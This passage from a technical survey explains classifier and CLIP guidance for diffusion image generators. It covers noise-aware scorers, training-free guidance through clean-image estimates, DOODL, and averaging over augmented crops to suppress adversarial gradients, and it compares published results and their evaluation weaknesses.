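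The theorem's bound limits how steeply the loss can change, but even at high noise it doesn't prove that an invisible change to the image has little effect. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255 moves the image a distance of √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.5. At σ = 1, the bound allows such a change to shift the loss by up to 1.2, which is more than half of the range from −1 to 1. At σ = 0.1, it allows a shift of 12, which is larger than the whole range, so the bound doesn't restrict the loss.

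The theorem also requires a bounded loss. CLIP's cosine similarity satisfies this with C = 1, but the negative log-probability used in classifier guidance grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

A trained noise-aware classifier differs from the idealised average in two further ways. First, the theorem adds fresh noise around a given image and averages a fixed loss. The classifier instead receives an image that is already noisy, and it learns how likely each class is given that image. With perfect training, its output would be an average over all the clean images that could lie under the noise:

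p(y | xₜ) = average of p(y | x₀) over the clean images x₀ that could have produced xₜ

This average is also smooth. Sahu and colleagues prove that the gradient of its logarithm has a length of at most 2√ᾱₜ · R / (1 − ᾱₜ), where R is the largest distance of any clean image from zero. Their bound applies directly to the log-probability, and it also weakens toward the end of sampling, when 1 − ᾱₜ approaches zero.

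Second, a real network only approximates this average, from a finite number of training images, and can still contain ripples of its own.

Shen and colleagues compared classifiers by starting from a random background and taking 1,000 gradient steps toward a class, without a diffusion model. For the classes "cock" and "goldfinch", the noise-aware classifier produced pictures that resembled the bird, while an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, produced nothing recognisable. An adversarially robust classifier produced much more vivid pictures than the noise-aware one, and Shen and colleagues conclude that training on noisy images reduces adversarial gradients without removing them. The comparison uses example pictures for only two classes, so it doesn't show how large the difference is in general.

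### GLIDE's noise-aware CLIP

Nichol and colleagues applied the same approach to guidance by captions. They suspected that guidance by the public CLIP models lowers image quality because the intermediate images in a diffusion run are unlike the images those models were trained on. They therefore trained new CLIP models whose image encoder takes the noisy image xₜ and the step number t. They used the original CLIP training objective and the noise schedule of the diffusion model that CLIP was going to guide. The models worked on 64 × 64 pixel images, and a separate diffusion model enlarged the results to 256 × 256.

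Earlier programs, including a popular one by Katherine Crowson, guided diffusion models with public CLIP models. They usually needed carefully tuned augmentations and extra loss terms to produce recognisable pictures. Nichol and colleagues suspected that these additions mainly made up for CLIP's lack of training on noisy and blurry images. If so, a CLIP model trained on noisy images should work without them.

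In an appendix they compared the two approaches on diffusion models trained on ImageNet. Crowson's program used an ordinary CLIP to guide a 256 × 256 model, with augmentations and extra losses. The simpler method used a noise-aware ViT-B CLIP, trained on the original CLIP data, to guide a 64 × 64 model at a fixed scale of 15. The 64 × 64 model needed a class label at every step, so they gave it a different random one each time, leaving CLIP as the only consistent source of information about the caption. They judged the simpler method's images to be of equal or higher quality, and took this as a sign that training on noisy images helps.

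The evidence is a set of sample pictures for three captions: "a corgi in a field", "a dumpster full of trash" and "a monkey eating a banana". Nichol and colleagues report no scores or human ratings for this comparison. Besides using different CLIP models, one method generated images directly at 256 × 256 pixels while the other generated small images and enlarged them, so some of the difference in quality could come from the enlarging model. A cleaner test would run an ordinary and a noise-aware CLIP on the same diffusion model with the same settings. The comparison does show that a noise-aware CLIP can produce recognisable images without augmentations or extra losses.

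In GLIDE's main experiments, CLIP guidance used a noise-aware model, and human raters still preferred the images from classifier-free guidance. The paper doesn't establish that a noise-aware CLIP is safe from adversarial images.

### When a well-trained classifier gives a reliable gradient

Shen and colleagues' bound limits how steep an averaged loss can be, but a small gradient can still point the wrong way. Sahu and colleagues address the gradient's accuracy. Their counterexamples, described in the previous section, show that low classification error isn't enough to ensure an accurate gradient, and their main theorem states what else is needed.

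They measure classification error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the classifier's, averaged over noisy images. Suppose this is at most ε² at a given noise level. The theorem assumes that the clean images are bounded, as pixel values are, and that the wanted class has a positive probability P(y). It also assumes that the classifier's log-probability is twice differentiable and that its first and second derivatives obey limits like those that hold for the true probabilities. The mean squared error of the guidance gradient is then at most

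constant · ε · (d + logarithmic terms) / (σ² · P(y))

Here d is the number of pixel values and σ is the noise level.

When the classification error, measured by the divergence ε², falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the gradient error falls by a factor of only about 10. Sahu and colleagues also construct a case in which the gradient error is proportional to ε, so no proof under the same assumptions could give a faster rate. A small improvement in a classifier's training loss therefore guarantees only a modest improvement in its gradient.

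The bound is also 100 times larger at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1, which agrees with the smoothing argument, and it is larger for rare classes. The theorem applies only if ε is at most P(y)/√2. With 1,000 equally common classes, as in a balanced version of ImageNet, P(y) is 0.001, so the divergence would have to be below 0.0000005. Practical ImageNet classifiers are unlikely to come close to this, so the theorem is more useful for explaining what makes gradients reliable than for guaranteeing that a particular system's gradients are.

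A further theorem bounds the divergence between the distribution of generated images and the one that perfect guidance at the same scale would give. The classifier's contribution to the bound is proportional to the square of the scale, so going from scale 1 to scale 10 multiplies it by 100. The bound also grows when the wanted class is rare. This doesn't contradict Dhariwal and Nichol's success at scale 10, because they measured how realistic and varied the images were, not how closely they matched those of perfect guidance.

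Three groups of experiments accompany the proofs. In the first, Sahu and colleagues compared four rules for how fast their artificial ripples shrink as the ripples' frequency rises. When they matched the four rules at roughly equal classification error, the gradient error still differed greatly. It was smallest for the rule under which the ripple's slope goes to zero.

The second experiment used two classes of points in 50 dimensions, each drawn from a Gaussian. The true probabilities have an exact formula, so the gradient error can be computed. Sahu and colleagues fitted a smooth statistical model to between 200 and 5,000 samples and repeated each run 20 times. The classification error and the gradient error both fell with more samples, as the theorem predicts. This is an easy case because the fitted model had the same form as the process that generated the data.

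The third experiment is the closest to practice. They trained two classifiers on noisy versions of MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The networks had the same structure and differed only in their activation functions, the simple non-linear functions applied between layers. One network used GELU and tanh, which are smooth. The other used ReLU and Hardtanh, which have sharp corners where the gradient jumps. The two were almost equally good as classifiers:

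| Activation functions | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth (GELU, tanh) | 86.7% | 0.4013 |
| With corners (ReLU, Hardtanh) | 86.1% | 0.4018 |

The smooth network had much smaller gradients and second derivatives. When each network guided a diffusion model, a third classifier, trained separately on clean digits, recognised the intended digit more often in the images guided by the smooth network. Both networks were trained on noisy images, so noise training did not make them equally good guides. The experiment used tiny black-and-white images and relied on a classifier to evaluate them. It would be worth repeating on photographs with human raters, especially since replacing the activation functions takes almost no work.

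### The cost of a new scorer

For a fixed set of labels, training a noise-aware classifier takes little compute compared with training the diffusion model. Dhariwal and Nichol's 256 × 256 system took 962 V100-days to train (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 processor), including 46 for the classifier. When they trained the classifier for 150,000 iterations instead of 500,000 and used a diffusion model from an earlier point in its training, the classifier took 14 V100-days and the FID rose only from 6.49 to 6.68.

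The larger drawback is that each scorer has a narrow use. Dhariwal and Nichol trained separate classifiers for images of 64, 128, 256 and 512 pixels, and the smallest size used a different noise schedule from the others. A new set of classes requires another classifier and labelled images to train it on. Dhariwal and Nichol list this dependence on labelled data as a limitation of their method.

A noise-aware CLIP accepts any caption, so it does not need retraining for new labels, but training it takes far more computation. Nichol and colleagues trained theirs for 390,000 iterations with about 32,000 image-caption pairs in each, or more than 12 billion pairs counting repeats. They released a smaller noise-aware CLIP and used it to guide both a small version of GLIDE and a public ImageNet model, each at 64 × 64 pixels. The same CLIP can guide more than one diffusion model if they share an image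 size and a way of adding noise, but a model that differs in either would generally need a new one.

Other kinds of control add to the work, because steering by face identity, a sketch or a map of where objects should go requires a noisy-image version of each network involved. Shen and colleagues describe a less demanding method, which trains a new network to take the noisy image and reproduce the output that an existing network gives for the clean one. This needs no labels, but they point out that the result does not accurately approximate the exact guidance signal.

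Exact guidance depends on the average of exp(−loss) over the possible clean images, not on the average loss. Suppose two clean images are equally likely to lie under the noise, one with a loss of 0 and the other with a loss of 10. A network trained to predict the loss with squared error would learn the average, 5. The exact value is −log of the average of exp(0) and exp(−10), which is about 0.69, because one clean image with a low loss is enough to keep the value low.

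## Guiding with scorers trained only on clean images

Training-free guidance uses a clean-image scorer as released, so no new scorer has to be trained. At each step the sampler estimates the clean image and gives the scorer that estimate instead of the noisy image. Many such networks are free to download, so a user can steer by almost anything a network can measure. Shen and colleagues steered a model of faces with a network that divides a face into regions, another that turns a photograph into a sketch, and CLIP.

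In *TFG*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024) built one algorithm that includes the earlier training-free methods as special cases. The algorithm improved performance by 8.5% on average over 7 diffusion models, 16 tasks and 40 targets. According to *TFG*, the earlier methods could fail even on simple tasks.

### Scoring the clean-image estimate

One guided step goes as follows:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise ε̂ in the current image xₜ.
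2. The sampler computes the clean-image estimate from this prediction:

   x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

3. The scorer rates x̂₀, and a loss ℓ measures how far the rating is from the wanted one.
4. Back-propagation carries the gradient of the loss through the scorer to x̂₀, and from there through the diffusion model to xₜ.
5. The sampler produces the next image as usual and then moves it a little against the gradient.

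If ᾱₜ is 0.64, a noisy pixel's value is 0.70 and the predicted noise is 0.5, the estimate for that pixel is (0.70 − 0.6 · 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.50. The formula in the second step is called Tweedie's formula. With a perfect noise prediction, it gives the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image, weighted by their probability given that image.

Using this average introduces an error. As the previous section noted, exact guidance averages exp(−ℓ) instead, so its signal is

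∇ log (average of exp(−ℓ(x₀)) over the possible clean images x₀)

and Lai and colleagues explain that nobody can compute it in general, because it requires going through all the possible clean images. Training-free guidance moves the average inside the loss:

∇ log exp(−ℓ(average of x₀)) = −∇ ℓ(x̂₀)

The exact and training-free values can be far apart. Suppose a pixel of the clean image is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the loss ℓ is 10 at both values but 0 at 0.5. The exact value, −log of the average of exp(−ℓ), is then 10. The training-free value is the loss at the average pixel value, 0.5, so it is 0. Shen and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Lu and colleagues that training-free guidance does not approximate the exact signal.

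One proposed fix averages exp(−ℓ) over several noisy copies of x̂₀, which represent the possible clean images. Shen and colleagues found that this works for one-dimensional data but not for images. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the copies lie on a thin shell around x̂₀, and the plausible clean images are unlikely to lie on that shell.

The backward pass through the diffusion model in step 4 also changes the gradient. By a known identity, it multiplies the scorer's gradient by

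√ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) · Cov(x₀ | xₜ)

The last factor is the covariance of the possible clean images, which describes how much each pixel varies among them and which pixels vary together. Multiplying by it removes changes in directions in which those images don't differ and spreads a change in one pixel to the pixels that vary with it.

Shen and colleagues tested guidance on simulated human movement, using a loss that measured only where the person stood in the last frame. With MPGD, a method that skips the backward pass through the diffusion model, the gradient changed only that frame, and the person did not reach the target. Methods that included the backward pass spread the changes to earlier frames too.

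Multiplying by the covariance doesn't remove adversarial changes. At a noisy step, the possible clean images differ in colour and fine texture, so the covariance lets such changes through. BigGAN's decoder had the same limitation in the dog-and-cat example.

### A failed run with a low loss

Shen and colleagues guided a diffusion model trained on ImageNet toward the class "indigo bird", using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the scorer. For comparison, they computed the loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. They plotted the loss for one successful run and one failed run. In both, the loss swung up and down during the noisy early steps, then dropped quickly to a low level.

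They explain the drop by treating guidance as ordinary optimisation. Late in sampling, the diffusion model changes the image only slightly at each step, so it cannot undo each gradient step's progress. Under assumptions about the smoothness of the networks, they prove that the loss then falls at a steady rate. The proof covers only the loss, which a faint pattern can lower as much as a visible bird can, so a low final loss doesn't show that guidance worked.

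The failed run fits the comparison in the previous section, where the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50 alone produced nothing recognisable. Shen and colleagues also prove that a less smooth guidance signal increases the sampler's error for a given number of steps. Training-free guidance lacks the smoothing effect of noise training, so it needs more steps to reach the same accuracy.

### Averaging over altered estimates

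A direct way to smooth the scorer would be to average its gradient over many noisy copies of the clean-image estimate, but for pictures this takes an impractically large number of copies. Shen and colleagues instead alter the estimate by shifting it, resizing it, changing its colours or cutting out a patch. These alterations vary in far fewer ways than pixel noise does, so fewer copies are enough. At each step the method averages the gradient over a set T of alterations,

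gₜ = (1 / |T|) · Σ ∇ ℓ(T(x̂₀))

and subtracts η · gₜ from the next image, where η is the step size. With 10 alterations, the gradients of the same ResNet-50 began to show the colour and shape of the target bird.

They made a second change, to the step size. Their rule, adapted from one called the Polyak step size, replaces the step η · gₜ with

η · (‖ε̂‖ / ‖gₜ‖²) · gₜ

The length of this step is η · ‖ε̂‖ / ‖gₜ‖, so it grows when the gradient shrinks. With 50 sampling steps, the new rule could turn faces to the left when the unguided model mostly produced faces turned to the right, but the earlier method FreeDoM could not.

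Shen and colleagues added both changes to FreeDoM and tested the result on faces, with 1,000 conditions of each kind. The distance in the table is how far the images are from the requested condition, and lower is better for both measures.

| Condition | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, with both changes | FID, FreeDoM | FID, with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of face regions | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
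| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Caption | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

On ImageNet with captions, the two changes raised the CLIP score from 25.9 to 27.7. CLIP-B/16 guided the generation and CLIP-L/14 computed the score, which makes it harder for adversarial images to inflate the result. Shen and colleagues also noticed that FreeDoM sometimes produced badly shaped objects, and thought adversarial gradients were the likely cause.

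These tables don't separate the effect of the altered copies from the effect of the step size. The movement experiment suggests that the step size matters a good deal. It used no altered copies, because its loss came from a formula rather than a neural network, yet the method still had much lower losses than FreeDoM. For the prompt about a person walking, the distance loss was 0.43, compared with 1.64 for FreeDoM, and the penalty for hitting obstacles was 0.31, compared with 7.55.

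The altered copies add little computing time because the scorer is much smaller than the diffusion model. On one Nvidia A100 processor, a step took 0.541 seconds without them, 0.571 seconds with 10 and 0.625 seconds with 30.

FreeDoM and several related methods also use "time travel". After a guided step, the sampler adds noise to return the image to the previous noise level, then repeats the step, sometimes ten times. Shen and colleagues prove that each repetition brings the distribution of images closer to the one the diffusion model learned, up to the sampler's error. The fresh noise removes part of what an adversarial gradient has added, but each repetition requires another run of the diffusion model.

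### Keeping the gradient steady between steps

A gradient that changes direction at every step largely cancels itself out over a run. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They call a classifier "robust" if it was trained on images with the diffusion model's noise, so the term means noise-aware here, not adversarially robust.

They made a data set, SportBalls, because the classes in ImageNet overlap. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows one of four kinds of ball at a random position, size and angle on a white background. They trained two identical small classifiers, one on clean images and one on noisy images. Both were right more than 99% of the time on clean images. On noisy images, the clean-image classifier was right 26.65% of the time, hardly better than guessing among four classes, compared with 64.1% for the noise-aware classifier.

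During sampling, they measured the cosine similarity between each guidance vector and the one from the previous step. The noise-aware classifier's vectors stayed closely aligned, while those of the clean-image classifier were almost at right angles, as random directions would be. Giving the clean-image classifier an estimate of the clean image made its vectors more consistent, especially toward the end of the run.

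They also smoothed the gradients with Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients and divides it by a running measure of their size. The table gives the results for each combination, based on 64 generated images.

| Guidance signal | FID, clean-image classifier | Accuracy, clean-image classifier | FID, noise-aware classifier | Accuracy, noise-aware classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the noisy image | 126.5 | 15.6% | 26.6 | 96.9% |
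| Gradient through the clean-image estimate | 103.3 | 39.1% | 38.1 | 81.3% |
| Adam only | 127.5 | 15.6% | 26.6 | 92.2% |
| Clean-image estimate and Adam | 24.3 | 85.9% | 34.5 | 78.1% |

Adam alone made the clean-image classifier's gradient steadier but didn't improve the images, since a steady gradient doesn't help if it points in the wrong direction. The clean-image estimate alone helped somewhat, and combining it with Adam helped a great deal. The estimate worsened results for the noise-aware classifier, perhaps because that classifier had trained on noisy images and now received denoised ones. Vaeth and colleagues suspect the cause is too much smoothing.

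The accuracy figures come from the same classifier that guided the generation, so an adversarial image would count as a success. FID doesn't have this problem, but an FID computed from 64 images is unreliable.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, repeated the work on a larger scale, with 50,176 generated images per setting. They used a version of SportBalls with three balls and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the target was the label "female". On noisy CelebA images, the clean-image classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noise steps. Giving the classifier the clean-image estimate restored high accuracy, but its gradient still changed more between neighbouring steps than that of a noise-aware classifier.

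Adam did worse this time. Its division by the gradients' size amplified the differences between steps, and FID rose quickly with the guidance scale. A plain moving average worked better:

new average = 0.99 · old average + 0.01 · new gradient

The average starts at zero, so it reaches only about 10% of a steady gradient after 10 steps and about 63% after 100. Vaeth and colleagues chose this slow start because the earliest estimates are the least reliable. The slow start also weakens guidance while the sampler is determining the layout, which might make it harder to change what the picture shows.

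On CelebA, the clean-image estimate and the moving average together reached a class FID (measured against real images of the target class only) of 13.9, better than the noise-aware classifier. On SportBalls, class FID fell from 155.2 without guidance to 18.5, and accuracy rose from 29.6% to 91.1%.

Vaeth and colleagues then guided an existing diffusion model for 256 × 256 faces. The guiding classifier labelled over 99% of 1,024 generated images as female, and the class FID improved by 7.5 points. However, faces that were male without guidance changed only slightly, toward what they describe as features the classifier takes to be female. We would expect near-perfect accuracy after slight changes if guidance partly exploits the classifier, and the experiment can't rule that out without a second classifier or human judges.

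### Estimates from different kinds of diffusion model

The quality of the clean-image estimate also depends on what the diffusion model predicts. Most of the models described so far predict the noise. Others predict the clean image directly, or a quantity called the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, compared the three, using a schedule in which the noisy image is

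zₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

Here t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean image x.

| The model predicts | Clean-image estimate | Factor that multiplies the model's error | Factor at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ε̂ | (zₜ − (1 − t) · ε̂) / t | (1 − t) / t | 9 |
| Velocity v̂ | zₜ + (1 − t) · v̂ | 1 − t | 0.9 |
| Clean image x̂ | x̂ | 1 | 1 |

For a model that predicts noise, the factor reaches 99 at t = 0.01 and keeps growing toward pure noise. The sampler sets the layout during these early steps, when guidance has the best chance of changing what the picture shows.

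A perfect network would give the same estimate whichever quantity it predicted, because its error in the noise would shrink as fast as the factor grew, so the comparison depends on the errors real networks make. Lee and Lee cite evidence that the error in the predicted noise does not shrink to zero at high noise.

They tested the theory on artificial data, points along two crossed lines in a space of up to 512 dimensions. The three networks differed only in whether they predicted the clean image, the velocity or the noise. With strong guidance in 512 dimensions, 93.3% of the points from the clean-image model stayed near the lines, compared with 21.5% for the velocity model and 0.5% for the noise model.

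The test on photographs used 143 bird species from 30 ImageNet classes. Classifier-free guidance steered each image toward the broad class, such as hummingbird, and the gradient of a bird classifier steered it toward one species. A separate classifier measured accuracy. The evaluation also included the FID between the generated images and a data set of real birds. In the table, DiT predicts noise and JiT-H predicts the clean image.

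| Model | Guidance strength | Accuracy | FID against all of ImageNet | FID against real birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0 | 14.1% | 5.5 | 42.8 |
| DiT | 0.1 | 26.7% | 6.7 | 38.1 |
| DiT | 0.5 | 29.6% | 14.2 | 36.7 |
| JiT-H | 0 | 14.0% | 5.5 | 41.0 |
| JiT-H | 3 | 26.6% | 6.9 | 32.9 |
| JiT-H | 8 | 26.0% | 12.2 | 30.6 |

At nearly the same accuracy, about 26.6%, JiT-H's images were clearly closer to real birds than DiT's. DiT reached the highest accuracy in the table at strength 0.5, but its images were still further from real birds than JiT-H's. Lee and Lee call images "adversarial-like successes" when they fool the classifier without resembling real members of the class.

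Their evidence fits a loss of variety better than a loss of realism. DiT's FID against real birds improved with guidance, and DiT had the highest precision of the models, which means its individual images looked realistic by that measure. Its recall was about 0.49, against up to 0.59 for JiT-H, and its pictures repeated the same poses and dark backgrounds. The bird FID pools all the species, so it can't detect a realistic picture of the wrong species.

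DiT and JiT-H differ in what they predict, but DiT also works on a compressed version of the image, while JiT-H works on pixels. Lee and Lee therefore compare other models as well. SiT, which has the same architecture and size as DiT but predicts velocity, reached a bird FID of 34.7 at the same accuracy. A JiT model with about a fifth as many parameters as DiT reached 31.3 at its best. PixelFlow predicts velocity and works on pixels, and its FID improved from 44.1 to 36.2 and then worsened to 47.7 as guidance grew stronger.

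An image's style score can improve even as its original object becomes unrecognisable to a classifier. In one test, guidance by CLIP ViT-B/16 moved DiT's images toward the style of a painting, and the style match also improved on a measure based on a different CLIP model, ViT-B/32. At the strongest setting, a separate classifier recognised the original object in only 1.5% of DiT's images, down from 89%. It still recognised the object in 80% of JiT-H's images at a strength that gave a somewhat weaker style match.

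### Backpropagating through the whole run

An alternative is to stop using one-step estimates. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023), Wallace, Gokul and colleagues compared these estimates with finished images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, for the prompt "A kangaroo in a field". The estimates were inaccurate at high noise, so the scorer's gradient was based on an image that the model was not going to produce.

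Their method, DOODL, scores the finished image and changes the random noise that the run started from:

1. The sampler turns the starting noise into a finished image in 50 steps.
2. The scorer rates 16 random crops of the image.
3. Back-propagation carries the gradient through all 50 steps to the starting noise.
4. The method moves the noise a small way along the gradient, restores its original length so that it still resembles ordinary starting noise, and repeats the run.

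Ordinary back-propagation through 50 sampling steps would take close to a terabyte of memory. Wallace and colleagues used EDICT, a version of the sampler that can run exactly backwards. It recomputes the intermediate images during the backward pass instead of storing them, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Because every image comes from an unmodified run of the sampler, the scorer can't add a pattern directly to the pixels. This protection is incomplete, as it is in a GAN, because some starting noise may lead to a realistic picture of the wrong thing that still gets a high score. Wallace and colleagues also limited the size of each gradient entry and added a little random noise at every update.

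They compared DOODL with one-step guidance on captions designed to be difficult. DOODL's CLIP scores were 2.6% to 3.1% higher, measured with a different CLIP model from the one used for guidance. Five people also compared pairs of images for the same caption. On the more unusual captions, DOODL's success rate was 11.3% higher than that of unguided Stable Diffusion and 6% higher than that of one-step guidance.

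With classifiers for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft types, DOODL lowered the FID per class by 3.2%, 5.3% and 0.4% compared with unguided images, while one-step guidance raised it by 6.1%, 0.27% and 13.7%. A harder test was to place a particular dog from a photograph in a new scene. In that test, 14% of DOODL's images were accepted by a majority of the human judges, compared with 1% for one-step guidance.

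The gains require much more computing time. On an A100 processor, unguided Stable Diffusion took 6 seconds per image and one-step guidance took 33 seconds. DOODL took 45 seconds per repetition and typically needed 10 to 50 repetitions, or about 7 to 38 minutes per image.

### Weak points in 2026

Training-free guidance still has trouble producing images of a requested class. In *Temporal Alignment Guidance*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested two standard methods on ImageNet classes, using their inventors' recommended settings. Diffusion posterior sampling, the simpler method, reached an accuracy of 24.5% and an FID of 196.9, while the TFG algorithm reached 14.3% and 231.0. These values are averages over several target classes and can't be compared directly with Dhariwal and Nichol's FIDs.

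Park and colleagues found that stronger guidance generally worsened results. When they raised the strength of diffusion posterior sampling from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FID rose from 217.1 to 384.8 and accuracy fell from 57.5% to 29.4%. On ImageNet, accuracy peaked at 28.5% at strength 2.5, while FID rose throughout. With Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier, by contrast, a guidance scale of 10 more than halved the FID of their unconditional model.

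Park and colleagues' remedy is an extra network that estimates how noisy the current image is. If the image doesn't match the noise level the sampler expects, the network's gradient moves it back toward that level. At strength 5 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 29.4% to 41.0% and lowered FID from 384.8 to 347.8, which is still very poor. It also requires some of the training that the method was supposed to avoid, although the network is small and does not depend on the target class.

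The published evaluations are weak as well. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods and found that 15 reported neither precision nor recall. Most computed FID from only 1,000 to 2,048 images, too few to compare methods reliably. At least four ran a high risk of circular evaluation. FreeDoM's tests used the same networks to guide the images and to judge them, and Shen and colleagues followed its set-up for faces. Of the experiments described here, only those with DOODL included human judgement.

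Shen and colleagues conclude that altered copies and better step sizes reduce adversarial gradients but can't eliminate them without further training. Their improved method still needs more sampling steps than classifier-free guidance.

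## Averaging over altered copies, combining scorers and restricting the image

People who made pictures with CLIP relied on averaging its gradient over altered copies of an image three years before Shen and colleagues did the same with a classifier. They often also followed several scorers at once and restricted the image so that faint patterns were hard to build up. None of these three methods requires training a new scorer.

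### Altered copies in VQGAN-CLIP

VQGAN-CLIP, which adjusts VQGAN's grid of codes to fit a caption, has been public since April 2021. Crowson and colleagues use the squared angle between the embeddings of picture and caption as the loss:

loss = θ², where cos θ = similarity(x, c)

For a single picture, this loss has a gradient in the same direction as plain cosine similarity, because θ depends only on that similarity. The gradient is 2θ / sin θ times as large, which is about 3.1 times at a similarity of 0 and 2.7 times at a similarity of 0.3. Using this loss instead of cosine similarity therefore gives almost no protection against adversarial images.

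The program protects against adversarial images by giving CLIP many random, altered crops of the current picture at each of the 400 steps. It may mirror a crop, rotate or stretch it, change its perspective, shift its colours or add Gaussian noise. The loss is the average over all these copies, and the Adam optimiser then updates the grid with a learning rate of 0.15. A crop can cut out an important object, but Crowson and colleagues found that this caused no problems in practice.

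They also compared pictures made with no alterations, with one kind of alteration, and with all kinds together. Rotating and stretching reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates. Changing the perspective made the three-dimensional layout more consistent, and adding noise separated the foreground better from the background.

Even with altered copies, the finished pictures often contained patches of unwanted texture. Crowson and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the N numbers Zᵢ in the grid:

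loss = CLIP loss + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢ²

The penalty pulls every number toward zero, so a number stays large only if this improves the match by more than it increases the penalty. The program lowers the weight α slightly during the run. In the example pictures for four captions, the versions made with the penalty had finer detail than those made without it, which tended to look muddled.

Crowson's notebook, a browser-based program for guiding diffusion models with CLIP, kept the altered copies. Nichol and colleagues suspected that such programs needed them mainly because CLIP had not been trained on noisy images. But altered copies also helped in VQGAN-CLIP, whose images contain no diffusion noise, so that can't be the only reason they work.

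### Why averaging over copies helps

Crowson and colleagues argue that averaging helps because the gradient from a single picture is noisy. Mirroring or recolouring a picture hardly changes its content, so in their account the average over altered copies gives a steadier direction.

Liu and colleagues give a different explanation, which concerns the score itself. Their FuseDream program raises a quantity they call AugCLIP:

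AugCLIP(x, c) = average of similarity(x′, c) over random alterations x′ of x

The alterations change the colours, shift or resize the picture, or cut out a patch. An adversarial change has to work on most of the altered copies to raise the average score by much, which is much harder than working on one picture. Liu and colleagues add that averaging makes the score smoother, and that the alterations do little harm because CLIP's training images already varied in colour, view and position.

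Suppose a scorer is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of +m and −m in alternating columns. Brightening the columns with positive weights by δ and darkening the others by δ creates faint stripes that raise the score by n · m · δ. If the picture is then shifted sideways by one pixel, every brightened column falls on a negative weight, and the stripes lower the score by n · m · δ instead. If the program shifts half of the copies this way, the average gain is zero, and so is the gradient of the average score in this direction. The optimiser therefore never adds the stripes.

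A scorer might have a weight of +m on each pixel inside a 100 × 100-pixel square and zero elsewhere. Brightening the square by δ raises the score by 10,000 · m · δ. After a one-pixel horizontal shift, 99 of the 100 columns still overlap, so the gain is 9,900 · m · δ. Averaging over the shifted and unshifted copies keeps 99.5% of the original gain.

Larger shifts also remove coarser patterns. With random shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, smooth stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep less than 1% of their effect, while the square keeps about half. The square would probably lose less than half of its effect on CLIP, because CLIP can recognise an object in more than one position.

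In this example, the gradient toward the stripes is exact, so computing it more precisely would not remove it. The shifts remove it by changing the score. Noise still matters because a program can only average over a limited number of copies. With 16 copies, the shifted and unshifted ones rarely balance exactly, and the remainder is typically a quarter of the original push toward the stripes. Its direction is random, so it mostly cancels over many steps, and using 64 copies would halve its typical size. More copies therefore make the optimiser move more steadily, while the kind of alteration determines which patterns raise the score.

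The VQGAN-CLIP comparison fits this account, since each kind of alteration improved the pictures in a different way, which would not be expected from noise reduction alone. Neither group ran an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

The stripes raise the score only in one position, but a patch of fur that raises it wherever it appears would still do so after any shift and most crops. This is probably why unwanted textures remained in VQGAN-CLIP even after averaging.

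### What AugCLIP changed in FuseDream

Liu and colleagues found that a single signed-gradient step easily raised CLIP's plain similarity but did not fool AugCLIP. In their dog-and-cat example, AugCLIP did not rise as much in the run that left the dog in place. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a warning sign, and checking for it takes only a few extra passes through CLIP.

AugCLIP still has many local maxima over BigGAN's codes, so FuseDream also changes the search. It generates 10,000 random codes, keeps at most 15 with the highest AugCLIP scores, and then optimises a weighted sum of them. The published scores reflect both AugCLIP and the new search method.

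Liu and colleagues tested the program on 30,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. One of their measures, R-precision, is how often a network picks the right caption for an image out of 100, where the other 99 are random. They computed it once with CLIP and once with a separate retrieval network.

| Images | FID | Right caption, picked by CLIP | Right caption, picked by the separate network |
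|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 6.09 | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep | 66.46 | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 21.16 | 96.4% | 65.6% |

When CLIP picks the caption, both CLIP-guided programs beat real photographs, which suggests that their scores partly reflect the guidance itself. With the separate network, BigSleep falls to 28.8%, while FuseDream stays close to the photographs. Adversarial content in BigSleep's images would explain its drop, but their unrealistic look could also have caused it. FuseDream changed the search as well as the score, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from averaging.

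### Crops of a finished diffusion image

Altered copies also help when the scorer rates a finished diffusion image. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) study a classifier's mistakes by generating images that make it confident. Like DOODL, their method back-propagates through a whole run of Stable Diffusion, but it adjusts the text inputs to each step as well as the starting noise. It uses 25 sampling steps and 15 rounds of optimisation. Before the classifier rates an image, the method takes 16 random crops and adds a little noise to each.

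One plot shows the classifier's gradient for a photograph of a house finch, with "gold finch" as the target class. Without altered copies, the gradient was very noisy and spread beyond the bird, but averaging over crops concentrated it there. Adding noise to the crops sharpened this focus further, though at a standard deviation of 0.5 the gradient became too coarse to use. The plot covers only this one photograph.

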